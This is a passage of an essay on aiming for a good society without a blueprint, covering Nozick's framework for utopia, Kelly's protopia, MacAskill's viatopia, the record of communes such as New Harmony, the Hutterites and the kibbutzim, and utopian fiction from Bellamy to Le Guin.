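Popper's explanation of how disagreement leads to violence, Hayek's two arguments, and Scott's account of Tanzania all depend on someone being able to impose a detailed plan. They are good reasons to keep such plans away from anyone who could enforce them, but they don't apply to people who hope for a distant ideal and keep asking others to choose it freely, as Hayek did in 1949.

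Berlin's conflict of values applies even if everyone agrees to take part, but only to ideals that promise every good in full. Gaus's argument and the theory of the second best are the most general, because even peaceful reformers can misjudge a distant society or copy the wrong parts of it. Popper's point that aims change over a long period of reform also applies to peaceful reformers. These arguments make it unwise to give up much for a detailed picture of the distant future, but someone can accept all of them and still care which way society is heading. MacAskill's viatopia and Robert Nozick's framework, in which people form and leave communities of their own, are both attempts to set a direction without a blueprint.

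## What can a society aim at without a blueprint?

Someone who rejects blueprints can still have an ideal. In *Picture Imperfect* (2005), the historian Russell Jacoby distinguishes blueprint utopians, who plan the future in detail, from iconoclastic utopians, who long for a better world but refuse to picture it. He counts the philosophers Ernst Bloch and Theodor Adorno among the iconoclasts and compares their refusal to the Jewish ban on images of God. Refusing to picture the ideal avoids most objections to blueprints, but it makes it hard to tell whether society is getting closer to that ideal.

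Eutopia, in MacAskill's sense, lies between the two. Any future worth at least 0.9 on the scale counts, so a civilization of monks and a civilization of explorers might both qualify, and nobody has to choose between them in advance. A fussy view narrows the range, but more than one future still qualifies. But a parliament can't vote for a score, so people who want to act need a more immediate aim.

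### Letting people sort themselves

Robert Nozick, an American philosopher, proposed an aim that needs no blueprint in the last chapter of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He lists dozens of people, including Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Moses and the baseball player Yogi Berra, and asks whether one kind of society could be best for all of them. He does not find this believable. His utopia is therefore a framework in which people form communities and leave the ones they dislike, and nobody may impose an ideal on anyone else.

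He supports it with a thought experiment.

1. You imagine a world to live in, along with everyone else in it. Each of them can then imagine another world and leave for it, and so can the people they imagine.
2. A world is stable if nobody in it can imagine another lasting world that they would rather live in. Nozick calls a world that people are free to leave an "association".
3. No stable association has a tyrant. Suppose ten people produce 100 units of goods, and one of them takes 55 and leaves 5 for each of the others. If the other nine could produce 90 without him, they would leave and have 10 each. The same goes for any group that would do better alone.
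4. Members receive what they add. If a group would have 100 units without you and 112 with you, it won't give up more than 12 to get you. If it offers only 8, a similar group can offer 9. People can imagine any number of groups, so the bidding continues up to 12.

Members can also gain more than anyone gives up for them, because they enjoy the company of people with different talents, and those people may lose nothing by it. Nozick therefore expects stable associations to be diverse.

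He has to forbid imagining slaves who want only to serve you and so would never leave. A company that designed contented digital servants would be creating such slaves in reality. He also doesn't prove that a stable association exists. For example, if *n* people together produce *n*² units and share them equally, each gets *n*, so everyone always prefers a larger group.

In the real world, communities take the place of imagined worlds. Nozick thinks the framework would be useful even if one kind of society were best for everyone, because people would still have to discover which kind that was. A "design device" produces a single plan through deliberation, while a "filter device" starts with many candidates and removes the bad ones. Filtering takes less knowledge, since people can often recognize a life they don't want without being able to describe the one they do. In the framework, they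 filter communities by leaving or changing them. As communities improve, people become harder to please and have better ideas for new ones. They can also retry a kind of community that failed before when conditions change, which biological evolution can't easily do.

But this filter removes places that people want to leave, and those aren't always the bad ones. A community may last because it is comfortable or because its members have many children. The filter also misses wrongs done to those who can't leave, such as farmed animals.

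### Who can really leave?

Bader points out in *The framework for utopia* that a community's stability doesn't show that its members think it best unless they can leave without losing anything. Suppose a woman values life in her community at 60 and life in another at 80, but moving would mean losing friends, work and savings that she values at 30. She stays, though she would rather live in the other community. A grant worth a little over 10 to her would be enough for her to move, but Nozick's minimal state, which only protects people from force, theft and fraud and enforces contracts, couldn't tax anyone to pay for it. Bader thinks a larger state might sometimes bring people closer to their own utopias.

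He also finds that the argument permits things Nozick would have hated. If utopia requires only that everyone alive prefers their own community, a government could achieve it by killing or brainwashing the dissatisfied. Nozick's theory of rights forbids this, but he meant his argument about utopia to work without that theory. The two also conflict when someone signs a contract to stay in a community for life and then changes her mind. His theory of rights lets the community hold her to the contract, while his argument about utopia requires that she be free to leave.

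Children don't choose their community. Nozick says they must somehow learn what else the world offers, but he acknowledges that parents may not want them to hear about a sexually free community a hundred miles away, and he doesn't solve the problem. The US Supreme Court faced a version of it in *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), when it let Amish parents take their children out of school after eighth grade. Justice William Douglas dissented in part, because the Court had not considered what most of the children wanted. The large majority of Amish children stay as adults, perhaps because the life is good, or perhaps because it is hard to leave with eight years of schooling and few friends outside.

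Requiring communities to teach children about other ways of life would favor communities that still appeal to children who know the alternatives. The framework isn't neutral in other ways either. Nozick calls utopians "imperialistic" if they would force everyone into their pattern, and he accepts that they will oppose the framework. Bader replies that imperialists can still live in a community run exactly as they like. He argues that a framework can satisfy everyone's wishes about their own community at once, but not everyone's wishes about other people's. This is a good reply to someone who just wants to rule the neighbors, but a weaker one to someone who wants the neighbors to stop torturing animals.

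Advanced AI may make such a framework harder to maintain. Ramsahoye (2026), in *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia?*, fears that one culture could use AI to manipulate people everywhere and absorb all the others. That would leave people only one community to choose from. Communities might respond by sealing their borders against people and ideas, or even by designing citizens who never want to leave, but sealed borders would also stop people from choosing. Nozick's filter needs partly open borders, and nobody knows how to keep them that way for centuries.

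### One percent a year

In *Protopia*, a 2011 post on his blog The Technium, the technology writer Kevin Kelly says he has never met a utopia he would want to live in. Instead of picturing an ideal society, he proposes "protopia", a state of society that is a little better today than it was yesterday.

In a later essay, Kelly puts the improvement at 1 or 2% a year. At 1%, a society would be 2.7 times as good after a century and about 20 times as good after three. Every solution creates new problems, as ships led to shipwrecks and cheap food led to obesity, but people also gain more options. Three hundred years ago most people could only farm, whereas now many can become chefs, mathematicians or web designers.

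Kelly's arithmetic is loose. He also says that the world can be 49% bad as long as 51% is good, but a world that stays 51% good isn't improving. Still, the long rise in health, literacy and safety that he points to is evidence that small gains add up.

Kelly admits that protopia works only if nothing interrupts the compounding of progress. At 1% growth a year, a disaster that destroyed half of what people had built would undo about 70 years of progress. He therefore supports asteroid tracking and nuclear monitoring, which go somewhat beyond fixing today's problems.

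MacAskill's essay *Viatopia* (Forethought, 2026) groups protopia with Popper's piecemeal reform and objects that neither helps people rank many huge problems that arrive at once. For example, neither helps a society decide whether to speed up AI to cure diseases sooner or slow it down to become wiser and better coordinated first. A commenter on *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* (MacAskill, 2026), a copy of the essay with fuller notes, asked when MacAskill's approach and Kelly's would recommend different actions, since both favor things like wealth and science. They would probably differ most over irreversible choices that bring quick gains, such as selling distant star systems to pay for hospitals.

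### A good place to stop and think

MacAskill's alternative is viatopia, a halfway stage that puts society on course for a near-best future even if nobody yet knows what that future would look like. He compares society to lost travelers who don't know where they should end up but can see they should climb to higher ground.

The idea grew out of the "long reflection", which MacAskill and Toby Ord had promoted earlier. Humanity would first make itself safe from catastrophe, then debate what the most flourishing society would be. Ord estimates in *The Precipice* that the expansion of the universe puts about one part in five billion of the reachable universe out of reach each year, so a thousand years of debate would lose only about one part in five million. But such a long debate makes sense only in a very safe society, because even a 0.01% yearly risk of extinction would add up to almost 10%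 over the same period.

In his notes, MacAskill defines a viatopia more precisely as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible future. That is at least five times his estimate of what a surviving civilization can expect by default. This definition doesn't quite fit the idea, because a society with a 55% chance of the best feasible future and a 45% chance of extinction would qualify, and few people would call that "on track". For those who reject such numbers, he offers an alternative definition, a society with a very high chance of a near-best outcome and a very low chance of an astronomically bad one, which excludes this case.

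To work out what a viatopia would need, MacAskill borrows from the political philosopher John Rawls. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls wanted to compare people's shares without judging their aims, so he looked at "primary goods", which rational people want whatever else they want. Examples include health, wealth and freedom of thought. MacAskill suggests that societies have primary goods too, which help them whatever future their members want:

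- plenty of material wealth
- advanced science and technology
- ways of cooperating that prevent war and other destructive competition
- the means to benefit from trade
- very little risk of catastrophe

These would help with terrible aims as well as good ones. MacAskill therefore adds conditions that would help a society steer toward the best futures:

- a wide variety of futures remain possible
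- people are able and motivated to reflect on their values
- collective debate lets better arguments and ideas win over time
- decision-making helps people realize what they value as fully as possible
- these arrangements are stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them

Both lists are provisional. The philosopher Thomas Nagel objected to Rawls in the 1970s that primary goods aren't equally useful for every way of life, and the same objection applies to the analogy. Money is more useful to a collector than to a hermit. Similarly, a society that thinks luxury corrupts people may not want material abundance, though nearly every society has a use for safety.

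David Mathers, another commenter, noticed that neither list mentions concentration of power. A dictatorship could have all five primary goods. In an interview with Wiblin (2026), *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, MacAskill treated the distribution of power and the timing of major decisions as key questions for viatopia. He favors spreading power widely, partly because a single ruler would hear too little disagreement to correct bad values.

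One commenter proposed relying on markets, with laws against monopoly and taxes on harm to others. Ord answered that ideal markets guarantee only that nobody can gain without someone else losing. An outcome where one person lives splendidly and eight billion live in misery might still meet that condition. The commenter agreed that the plan would have to include redistribution.

### Could anyone build a viatopia?

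Mathers also asked why we should be better at describing viatopia than earlier generations were at describing utopia. MacAskill's best answer is that people can agree on useful means without agreeing on ends. This seems right for the primary goods but is less convincing for the steering conditions. Another commenter, Wei Dai, pointed out that people disagree strongly about which arguments are better, so they may not agree on which institutions let the better ones win. Dai thinks solving this would take a breakthrough in understanding how to do philosophy.

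Keeping options open may also require a power that could close them. Somebody has to stop a small group from releasing a plague or claiming a galaxy early, and anyone strong enough to do that might keep control permanently. MacAskill acknowledged "a huge tension" here when he and Wiblin discussed an international project to build superintelligence. He would rather have a coalition of democracies run it than one country. If each of five democracies had an independent 20% chance of becoming authoritarian, there would be about a 6% chance that at least three did and a 0.03% chance that all five did. The real risks would be higher if the same technology made coups easier everywhere. But MacAskill thinks the members would each insist on AI that refuses to help with a coup against any of them.

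He also compares viatopia to the US Constitutional Convention of 1787, which settled on a process for making decisions and left room to experiment. But the Constitution also shows that a founding process can protect a moral catastrophe, or a bargain that later generations would never make. It barred any amendment before 1808 that would have let Congress ban the import of slaves, and it still says that no state can lose its equal vote in the Senate without its consent.

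Some readers of Forethought's newsletter doubted that there would be time to reflect, and one doubted that any "we" could agree on anything important. MacAskill expects superintelligent AI to do so much of the thinking that the reflection could be quite short. But people would still have to act on the conclusions, and as we saw earlier, they may not. In another comment, Tristan Katz argued that if the transition is so dangerous, the priority is to delay it until it is safe. Jonas Hallgren replied that this assumes someone can delay it, and that people act more readily on a positive vision than on a warning.

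Most people may not want to reflect. Arel (2025), in *Viatopia and Buy-In*, says that people would have to agree to reflect before making changes that are hard to reverse, and then act on what they learned. Arel is fairly hopeful because most people are content once their main needs are met, and advanced AI could easily meet those needs. Contented people would have little reason to block a careful approach, but also little reason to defend it against a government or company that wanted to move faster. If institutions "gently encourage" an uninterested public to adopt wiser values, as Arel suggests, it might be hard to tell encouragement from manipulation.

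A newsletter reader asked whether a viatopia should ever end, since its members might one day mistake a narrow vision for a grand one. Arel likewise suggests that continuous reflection might be better than one process that settles everything. A society that kept reflecting could still act on its best current answers, but it couldn't keep every option open. For example, if it left a galaxy empty while it thought, it would eventually lose the chance to use that galaxy.

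### Improving the ship or looking for the island

Even viatopia is a step toward a near-best future. As we saw earlier, a reader asked Moorhouse why anyone should aim for something humanity will probably miss. The reader compared society to a ship drifting through better and worse waters, and wanted to improve the ship so that it reliably moves toward better ones. Moorhouse agreed that life on the ship matters too, and that futures don't divide neatly into success and failure. He treats asking whether an action makes great futures more likely as a rule of thumb, which doesn't justify handing all power to one ruler and hoping for the best. He hopes that both approaches will recommend much the same things in practice, such as preventing concentrations of power.

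The reader could still disagree. Suppose a plan aimed at the best feasible future has a 10% chance of reaching it and otherwise leads to a future worth 0.05 as much. Its expected value is 0.145, so a plan of steady improvement that is sure to reach 0.2 is better. But the reader also accepted a fussy view of value, on which even a very pleasant future might be worth only 0.001. A plan with a 1% chance of the best feasible future would then be worth ten times as much, even if it otherwise led to extinction. The objection is therefore strongest on the easygoing views that the reader rejects. Someone with a fussy view has a different reason to favor steady improvement: a society able to learn and change course is more likely to reach the best feasible future.

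## What happened when people founded ideal communities?

Nozick wanted people to test ideals by founding communities and seeing who stayed. Americans had been doing this since the seventeenth century, and Israelis later did it on a larger scale. The founders of these communities joined by choice, unlike the villagers whom Tanzania moved by force. New Harmony and the Hutterites both set out to share everything but had very different outcomes.

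### A town that failed and a sect that grew

Robert Owen, who had grown rich running a cotton mill in Scotland, believed that people's surroundings form their characters, so better surroundings would produce better people. In 1825 he bought an existing town on the Wabash River in Indiana, called it New Harmony and invited almost anyone who wanted to come. Several hundred people arrived within weeks, but the town had too few houses and skilled workers, and Owen spent much of the first year elsewhere promoting the plan. Early in 1826 the members adopted a constitution that made them equals who owned their property in common. They then quarreled about religion, how to govern themselves and who was working hard enough. Some groups broke away to form their own communities, and the experiment was over by the spring of 1827, having cost Owen most of his fortune.

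Owen's son Robert Dale Owen, who taught there, remembered some members as "lazy theorists, with a sprinkling of unprincipled sharpers thrown in". He came to think that equal pay drives out skilled and hardworking people and leaves the rest behind. Josiah Warren, another member, blamed "nature's own inherent law of diversity". He thought that the more the community demanded agreement, the more its members differed, and he later designed communities in which people kept their own property and made their own decisions. More money might have helped New Harmony keep its skilled members, but it probably would not have prevented the disagreements Warren described.

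The site wasn't to blame, because Owen had bought the town from followers of the German preacher George Rapp, who had shared their property there for ten years and prospered. They were also celibate and expected Christ to return soon. They moved to Pennsylvania, where their society lasted until 1905, when it had almost no members left. But Rapp's followers differed from Owen's in religion, language, leadership and experience, so we can't tell from the comparison which difference mattered.

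The Hutterites, a Protestant sect, began sharing their goods in Moravia in 1528, following the example of the first Christians. Persecution drove them east across Europe, and more than once they gave up common property and later restored it. In the 1870s about 1,250 of them moved from the Russian Empire to the Dakota Territory, where about a third settled in communal colonies and the rest took up private farms. During the First World War two young Hutterites who refused military service died after harsh treatment in American prisons, and most of the colonies moved to Canada.

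Roughly 50,000 Hutterites now live in several hundred colonies. Their population has grown almost entirely through births. Around 1950, women past childbearing age had given birth to about ten children each. When a colony reaches about 150 people, it buys land for a second one and divides.

Former members disagree about what that life is like. In *I Am Hutterite* (2007), Mary-Ann Kirkby, whose family left a Manitoba colony when she was ten, remembers it with affection and describes how hard it was to fit in outside. Nine others who left as young adults published a much harsher account in 2013, describing the colonies as controlling. People who leave have no right to a share of the property. When a Manitoba colony expelled several men for joining another church, they sued for their share of its assets, and in 1970 the Supreme Court of Canada ruled against them.

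### Do strict rules hold a community together?

In *Commitment and Community* (1972), the sociologist Rosabeth Moss Kanter compared 30 American communities founded between 1780 and 1860. She counted the nine that lasted at least 25 years as successful, and thought they had found ways to make members want to do what the community needed. She had already set out the theory in *Commitment and Social Organization* (1968). In her theory, members stay if they have given up pleasures and handed over property, because leaving would waste what they have put in. They grow close if they cut ties with outsiders and do things together. They obey if the group breaks down their pride, for example through public confession, and gives them something greater to believe in. The long-lived communities generally did more of these things than the short-lived ones.

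Kanter's evidence is weaker than it looks. The anthropologist Jonathan Andelson objected that she counted a practice if a community had it at any point in its history (Rubin, Willis and Ludwig, 2019, *Measuring Success in Intentional Communities*). A community that lasted sixty years had far more time to try celibacy than one that lasted two, so some practices may have been a result of survival rather than a cause of it. The sociologist John Hall reanalyzed her data in 1988 and found that commitment was also associated with a shared ethnic background and a shared belief in otherworldly powers. All nine of the long-lived communities were religious, and most consisted of German-speaking immigrants. Nine cases are too few to separate the effects of rules, faith and ethnicity.

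Larger studies compared religious communes with secular ones. *Where Have All the Communes Gone?* (by the sociologists Bader, Mencken and Parker, 2006; a different Bader from the critic of Nozick) reports both earlier results and new ones.

| Communes | Measure | Religious | Secular |
|---|---|---|---|
| 143 in the US, 1776–1900 | Survived ten years | 63% | 17% |
| 17 in California | Average life | 20 years | 10 years |
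| 453 in North America, listed in 1995 | Still active in 2000 | 86% | 78% |

One explanation is that members of a secular commune can see whether they are getting the better life it promised, whereas a religious commune can promise a reward after death, which living members can't check.

Another explanation is that strict rules may keep out free riders, people who take a share of what others produce without doing their part. Suppose a free rider can gain 10 units of benefit before the others notice and expel him, while an honest member gains 10 units every year for twenty years. If joining involves 15 units of hardship, the free rider ends up 5 units worse off and the honest member 185 units better off. Strict rules could deter free riders in this way even if they had no other use. The anthropologist Sosis (2003) built a model of how demanding a ritual must be to do this.

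Sosis and Bressler (2003), in *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, tested whether communes that demanded more of their members lasted longer, using 83 American communes of the nineteenth century. They counted each commune's demands on its members, such as giving up alcohol or wearing plain clothes. The religious communes made more than twice as many demands as the secular ones, and the religious communes that made more demands lasted longer. Once the researchers accounted for the number of demands, religion no longer predicted survival. But stricter secular communes did not last longer than other secular communes. If strict rules worked only by screening out freeloaders, they should have helped secular communes too. Perhaps people resent a sacrifice unless they think it is sacred, or perhaps devout groups adopt more rules.

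Modern evidence points to more ordinary causes of survival. Bader's team followed communes from a 1995 directory for five years. Those that owned their land had about 2.5 times the odds of surviving. A commune twice as large as another had about 40% better odds, and each extra year of age added about 8% to the odds. Entry fees and income sharing had no clear effect.

Bader and colleagues conclude that religion has no direct effect either, but their figures don't justify so firm a conclusion. Religious communes had about 1.8 times the odds of surviving in the raw data and about 1.5 times after the adjustments. Missing answers had reduced the sample to 233, which is too few to tell whether the second figure reflects chance or a real effect. The team also left out 96 communes that they couldn't trace. If all of those had closed, the share of communes that closed in five years would be a third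 rather than 19%.

All of this measures how long communities survived, but a community can last because its members are afraid to leave. Deborah Altus, writing about Kanter's 25-year test, asks whether we should regard short-lived communities as failures. New Harmony lasted two years, but it attracted scientists and teachers who stayed, and Robert Dale Owen later sponsored the bill that created the Smithsonian Institution.

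Rubin and colleagues instead measured how satisfied existing communities were with the way they made decisions, using 215 survey responses, most of them from a single spokesperson per community. Neither a community's age nor the number of its entry requirements made a clear difference. Communities with no leader, where members had an equal say, scored about 7.2 out of 10, compared with 6.4 for the others. But the questions were about whether decisions were fair and involved everyone, so communities built on equal participation were likely to score well. A spokesperson may also flatter the community, and nobody surveyed the people who had left. The same problem affects a 2017 finding, cited by Rubin and colleagues, that people in such communities are among the happiest anywhere.

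### The kibbutzim and the cost of leaving

In 1910 ten men and two women founded Degania, the first kibbutz, beside the Sea of Galilee. Under the original model, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israel's kibbutzim adapt to war, privatization, and a changing future*, members gave everything they earned to a common treasury and received equal support whatever their job. Children slept in separate houses, and members made decisions in an assembly.

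Almost all kibbutzim shared income equally for most of the twentieth century, although economists would expect equal sharing to drive away the best workers, attract people who expect to earn little and tempt everyone to slack off. *The Limits of Equality* (Abramitzky, 2007) explains this by treating a kibbutz as a form of insurance. The founders were young and didn't know which of them would turn out to be talented or fall ill, so equal shares protected them all, but sharing became harder once they knew.

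Suppose a kibbutz has two members, one who could earn 100 in the city and one who could earn 40. If they earn as much in the kibbutz as they would in the city and share equally, each gets 70, and the more productive member has a reason to leave. But if the kibbutz also owns orchards and a factory that bring in 30 per member, each gets 100. She then gains nothing by leaving, since members who leave can't take a share of the common property with them. Now suppose debts reduce the income from that property to 10 per member. Equal shares fall to 80, so to keep her the kibbutz must abandon equal sharing and pay her 100, which leaves 60 for the other member. He still gets more than the 40 he could earn outside.

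In the late 1980s, a government program to stop inflation left many kibbutzim unexpectedly poor, some much more than others. Abramitzky used two national censuses to follow 1,577 people who lived in kibbutzim in 1983. By 1995, 343 of them had left, and educated and skilled people were the most likely to leave. Richer kibbutzim lost fewer people and stayed more equal. Kibbutzim with a stronger socialist ideology also stayed more equal, but ideology explained less of the difference than wealth did, and it didn't clearly affect how many people left. Abramitzky (2004) also found in *Brain Drain and Adverse Selection* that people who moved into kibbutzim had worse prospects than comparable people who didn't.

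This is the best evidence on any of the proposed mechanisms, because the shock came largely from outside and hit communities with similar rules. It is still not an experiment, and well-run kibbutzim may have both borrowed less and kept their members happier. A Bank of Israel review of Abramitzky's book *The Mystery of the Kibbutz* notes that the data on exits cover only twelve years and warns against generalizing to longer periods.

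The founders' children had never chosen equality, and their beliefs were weaker than their parents', Abramitzky told Stanford Magazine. In a 2014 poll reported by the Jerusalem Institute, 53% of people in communal kibbutzim thought that admitting members' grown children would harm the kibbutz's chances of survival, compared with 18% in kibbutzim that had given up equal sharing.

Most kibbutzim have stopped pooling all their members' income. Members now keep part or most of what they earn, and a safety net supports those who earn little. Degania made the change in 2007. Getz and Goldemberg (2025), in a Hebrew-language survey for the University of Haifa, counted 34 kibbutzim that were still communal or partly communal at the end of 2024, 13% of the total. Two of them had already decided to reform.

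The reformed movement is thriving. Padova (2026), in the Israeli newspaper *Globes*, reports that the kibbutz population has almost doubled since 2005 and that most kibbutzim have long waiting lists. The share of kibbutzim with more than 100 million shekels in equity rose from 20% in 2009 to 39% in 2024. In 2026 the movement decided to found its first new kibbutzim in forty years, according to the Israeli news site Walla, and members are arguing bitterly about where to put them. By Kanter's standard the kibbutzim are a great success, but a founder of Degania might say that they survived without their original ideal.

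Their recovery also complicates Abramitzky's account. If wealth supports equality, we might expect kibbutzim that grew rich again to go back to equal shares, but most have not. Wealth may preserve an equal system more easily than it restores one, because members of reformed kibbutzim can own their homes and so would lose less by leaving, and because newcomers joined after the reforms.

### What abundance would change

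If machines did nearly all the work, free riding would matter much less, because nobody would depend on a neighbor's labor. Talented members would also have no higher wage to leave for. Even if some paid work remained, the difference between earning 100 and earning 40 would hardly matter if everyone owned the machines in common and each person received 500 a year from them. Equal sharing should therefore be much easier to sustain than it was in New Harmony or a kibbutz in debt, provided people really did own the machines in common.

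But common wealth also makes it harder for people to leave. In a rich, automated community, someone who forfeited her share by leaving would have no way to earn another, so leaving could be harder than leaving a Hutterite colony. Such a community would also lose the usual excuse for making it hard to leave, which is that it needs its members' skills. It could let people take their share with them, as few historical communities did.

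Equal pay may also have affected how much people studied. Abramitzky and Lavy (2014), in *How Responsive Is Investment in Schooling to Changes in Redistributive Policies*, found that students in kibbutzim that introduced unequal pay earlier invested more in high school, and later in further education. People who study partly for money might study less if education didn't raise their pay. That would be a loss on views that value knowledge for its own sake, though people with more free time might study more for pleasure.

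Abundance would do little to resolve the disagreements Warren described or to keep children from rejecting what their parents chose. The Hutterites handle the second problem by raising children almost entirely within the colony, in their own German dialect. A civilization with far better means of persuasion could do this more thoroughly. It might then last for millions of years with its founders' beliefs intact, and a study that judged communities by how long they lasted would rank it as the most successful.

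Every community here also had a larger society around it. Hutterites sell their crops to outsiders and use the outside courts, and kibbutzim rely on the Israeli state. Outsiders can also end an experiment. Próspera, a privately run zone on the Honduran island of Roatán, opened in 2020 under a law that let it write many of its own rules. Honduras repealed the law in 2022, and its Supreme Court ruled such zones unconstitutional in 2024. More often, unhappy members leave for the outside world, so those who stay look more contented and united than the whole group was. If a single design had covered a whole civilization, the two-thirds of Hutterite immigrants who preferred private farms would have had to live in the colonies too.

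## What do fictional societies and thought experiments show?

Novelists can imagine a whole world organized around one ideal, which nobody has seen. They can also remove scarcity, government, or unhappiness and describe what follows. They can therefore use a novel to test a claim about what makes a society good, although they also decide the result.

### Less work or better work

In Edward Bellamy's *Looking Backward* (1888), a man falls asleep in Boston in 1887 and wakes in 2000. The state owns all industry and gives everyone an equal share of the profits. People work from 21 to 45, the first three years as laborers, and then retire. Americans bought half a million copies by 1891, and fans formed over 162 clubs to promote its ideas, according to Jacobin's *Bellamy and Morris's Dueling Utopias* (2025). Bellamy treats work as a burden, so his good society organizes it efficiently and lets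 people stop in middle age.

The English poet and designer William Morris (1889), in a review also titled *Looking Backward*, called this a "machine-life". Morris was a socialist too, but he doubted that machinery would reduce work, because people who can produce more also want more. He was appalled at the idea of making a man of 45 change all his habits at once. Instead of reducing work, he wanted to take the pain out of it so that people would do it for pleasure. In Morris's own utopia, *News from Nowhere* (1890), people leave tedious jobs to machines and do the rest by hand because they enjoy it. An old man tells the visitor that making work enjoyable made all the other changes possible.

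Bellamy (1891), in a review titled *News from Nowhere*, replied that Morris was "provokingly silent" about how his imagined England worked. It has self-governing towns but no central government, so it is unclear who runs the railways. People take whatever they like from the shops, and their greatest fear is running out of work.

Morris saw that Bellamy hadn't considered that work might be one of the good things in life, and Bellamy saw that Morris had left out the organization his happy craftsmen would need. But neither novel could show whether machinery would reduce work. American factory workers worked about 60 hours a week in 1890 and work about 40 now, but output per worker has grown far more than hours have fallen, so both men were partly right.

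### Contentment

In Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932), the state grows children in bottles, conditions them to like the jobs it has chosen for them and hands out soma, a drug that removes any remaining unhappiness. Near the end, John, an outsider called the Savage, tells one of the world's rulers that he wants God, poetry and real danger. When the ruler says that this means claiming the right to be unhappy, along with the right to hunger, cancer and typhoid, John says he claims them all.

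Most readers side with John, but this is weaker evidence than it seems against the view that contentment is all that matters. His choice is unfair, because plenty of people have poetry without typhoid. Huxley admitted in a 1946 foreword that he had offered John only two options, both bad. Huxley's rulers also stunt the lower castes before birth and suppress serious science, so a reader may dislike the book's society for reasons unrelated to contentment.

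In *Island* (1962), Aldous Huxley described a better society than the one in *Brave New World*. The people of Pala also use a drug, raise children communally and condition them from infancy. But their drug makes them more aware of the world instead of less. Their conditioning teaches babies to feel friendly toward strangers and animals, and a child who is unhappy at home can move in with another family for a while. Readers who like Pala but dislike the earlier society can't be objecting to drugs or conditioning as such, since both societies use them. They seem to object to contentment that depends on ignorance, which is also the worry about adaptive preferences.

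But the Palanese didn't choose their conditioning either, and Huxley wanted us to like them. He also doesn't suggest that a good society would last. Pala has no army, and at the end of *Island* a neighboring dictator invades, partly for Pala's oil.

### Change, scarcity and helpful machines

H. G. Wells thought earlier utopias went wrong by treating society as finished. In *A Modern Utopia* (1905), he says that after Darwin an ideal society has to be a hopeful stage in a long series, much as MacAskill now says of viatopia. Wells's utopia is governed by the "samurai", volunteers who live by a strict rule. *Bread and Roses*, a survey of ideal societies, places the book in the tradition of Plato, and the samurai do resemble the guardians who rule Plato's ideal city. They are an awkward choice to govern a society that is meant to keep changing, because if only people who accept one rule can govern,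 it may be easy to change everything except that rule and who benefits from it.

The American novelist Ursula K. Le Guin looked for a similar problem in a society with no rulers. In *The Dispossessed* (1974), anarchists have settled a dry moon called Anarres, where they have no government, laws or property. Shevek, a physicist, gradually finds that some people have power anyway. A senior colleague decides which papers get published and takes partial credit for Shevek's. Anyone may refuse the work that the central labor office suggests, but few do during a famine, because their neighbors would despise them. Shevek and his partner spend four years apart as a result.

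Le Guin's *The Dispossessed* makes it easy to believe that abolishing the state wouldn't abolish power. It leaves unclear how much of the trouble on Anarres comes from anarchism and how much from poverty, since the society has both. A richer Anarres might have let Shevek stay at home, but it might also have lost the solidarity that shared hardship produced.

In the Culture novels of the Scottish writer Iain M. Banks (published from 1987), nothing is scarce, benevolent machines called Minds run everything, and people live for centuries without needing to work. Banks uses the novels to test whether people can still have a purpose. In *Look to Windward* (2000), a composer asks a Mind whether it could write a symphony as good as his. It could, so he asks why he should bother. The Mind points out that people still risk their lives climbing mountains even when others have flown to the top for a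 picnic.

Hurka would probably accept this answer, but it offers less to someone who wants to contribute something that others need. Banks's characters mostly find that purpose outside the Culture, by helping or interfering with less fortunate civilizations. In *Consider Phlebas* (1987), Banks says the Culture uses these good works to justify its easy life to itself. If every civilization became as comfortable as the Culture, this source of purpose would disappear, and the novels give little idea of what would replace it. *Deep Utopia* considers the same problem in a world where there are no outsiders who need help.

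### One child in a cellar

Le Guin, in *The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas* (1973), describes a happy city by the sea with no king, soldiers or slaves. Its people are intelligent adults who feel no guilt. But their happiness depends on a child of nearly ten, whom they keep naked, filthy and half-starved in a locked room. Nobody may even speak kindly to the child, and if anyone brought it out and comforted it, the city's happiness would end that day.

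Children in Omelas usually learn this between the ages of eight and twelve. Most are horrified, and some brood for years. Eventually they decide that the child is too damaged to enjoy freedom, and that there is nothing they can do. According to the narrator, knowing about the child also makes them gentle with their own children and gives their music its depth. A few people walk out of the city alone and never come back.

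Suppose 10,000 people each gain 50 units of wellbeing from this arrangement, and the child's life is worth −1,000. The total is 499,000, so keeping the child in the cellar is better on the total view. Counting suffering ten times as heavily only lowers the total to 490,000. Most readers still think the arrangement is terribly wrong.

Readers seem to object mainly to the way the citizens of Omelas use the child, which doesn't show that Omelas is a bad world. If the child instead had an untreatable disease that caused exactly as much misery and had nothing to do with the city's happiness, the totals of happiness and suffering would be the same, but few people would feel they had to leave. Someone who believes in individual rights can object to using the child and still accept that Omelas contains more good and less suffering than our own world, which has many children who suffer as much.

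The same goes for the people who leave. They don't help the child, but they refuse to benefit from a wrong. They can refuse without thinking it would be better if the city had never existed, which is roughly what a score below 0 would mean. The story supports counting goods and bads separately, so that a tiny share of bads can spoil a future, only if our reaction is about how good the world is. Much of our reaction seems to be about what people are morally allowed to do to one another.

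### The experience machine

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick imagines a machine that could give you any experience you wanted. You would float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain, and think you were writing a great novel or making a friend. You wouldn't know you were in the machine, and nobody would need you outside, because everyone else could plug in too. Nozick expected most people to refuse. He thought this was because we want to do things and be a certain kind of person, as well as have the experiences. If he was right, hedonism is false, since the machine would offer more pleasure than an ordinary life.

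Felipe De Brigard, then a graduate student at the University of North Carolina, suspected that people just dislike giving up the life they have. The Chronicle of Higher Education reported that he told undergraduates they had been in a machine all along and asked whether they wanted to leave. Dan Weijers, a philosopher in New Zealand, then tried to remove this bias altogether. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), he asked some students about Nozick's original machine and others about a stranger named Boris, who had spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and had nearly all of his best experiences in the machine. Later experiments varied the details again.

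| Experiment | People asked | Choice | Chose reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Brigard | 24 students | Leave the machine for an unknown real life | 54% |
| De Brigard | 24 students | Leave it for a maximum security prison | 13% |
| De Brigard | 24 students | Leave it for life as a rich artist in Monaco | 50% |
| Weijers, 2013 | 79 students | Enter Nozick's machine | 84% |
| Weijers, 2013 | 77 students | Boris, who would be much happier in the machine | 45% |
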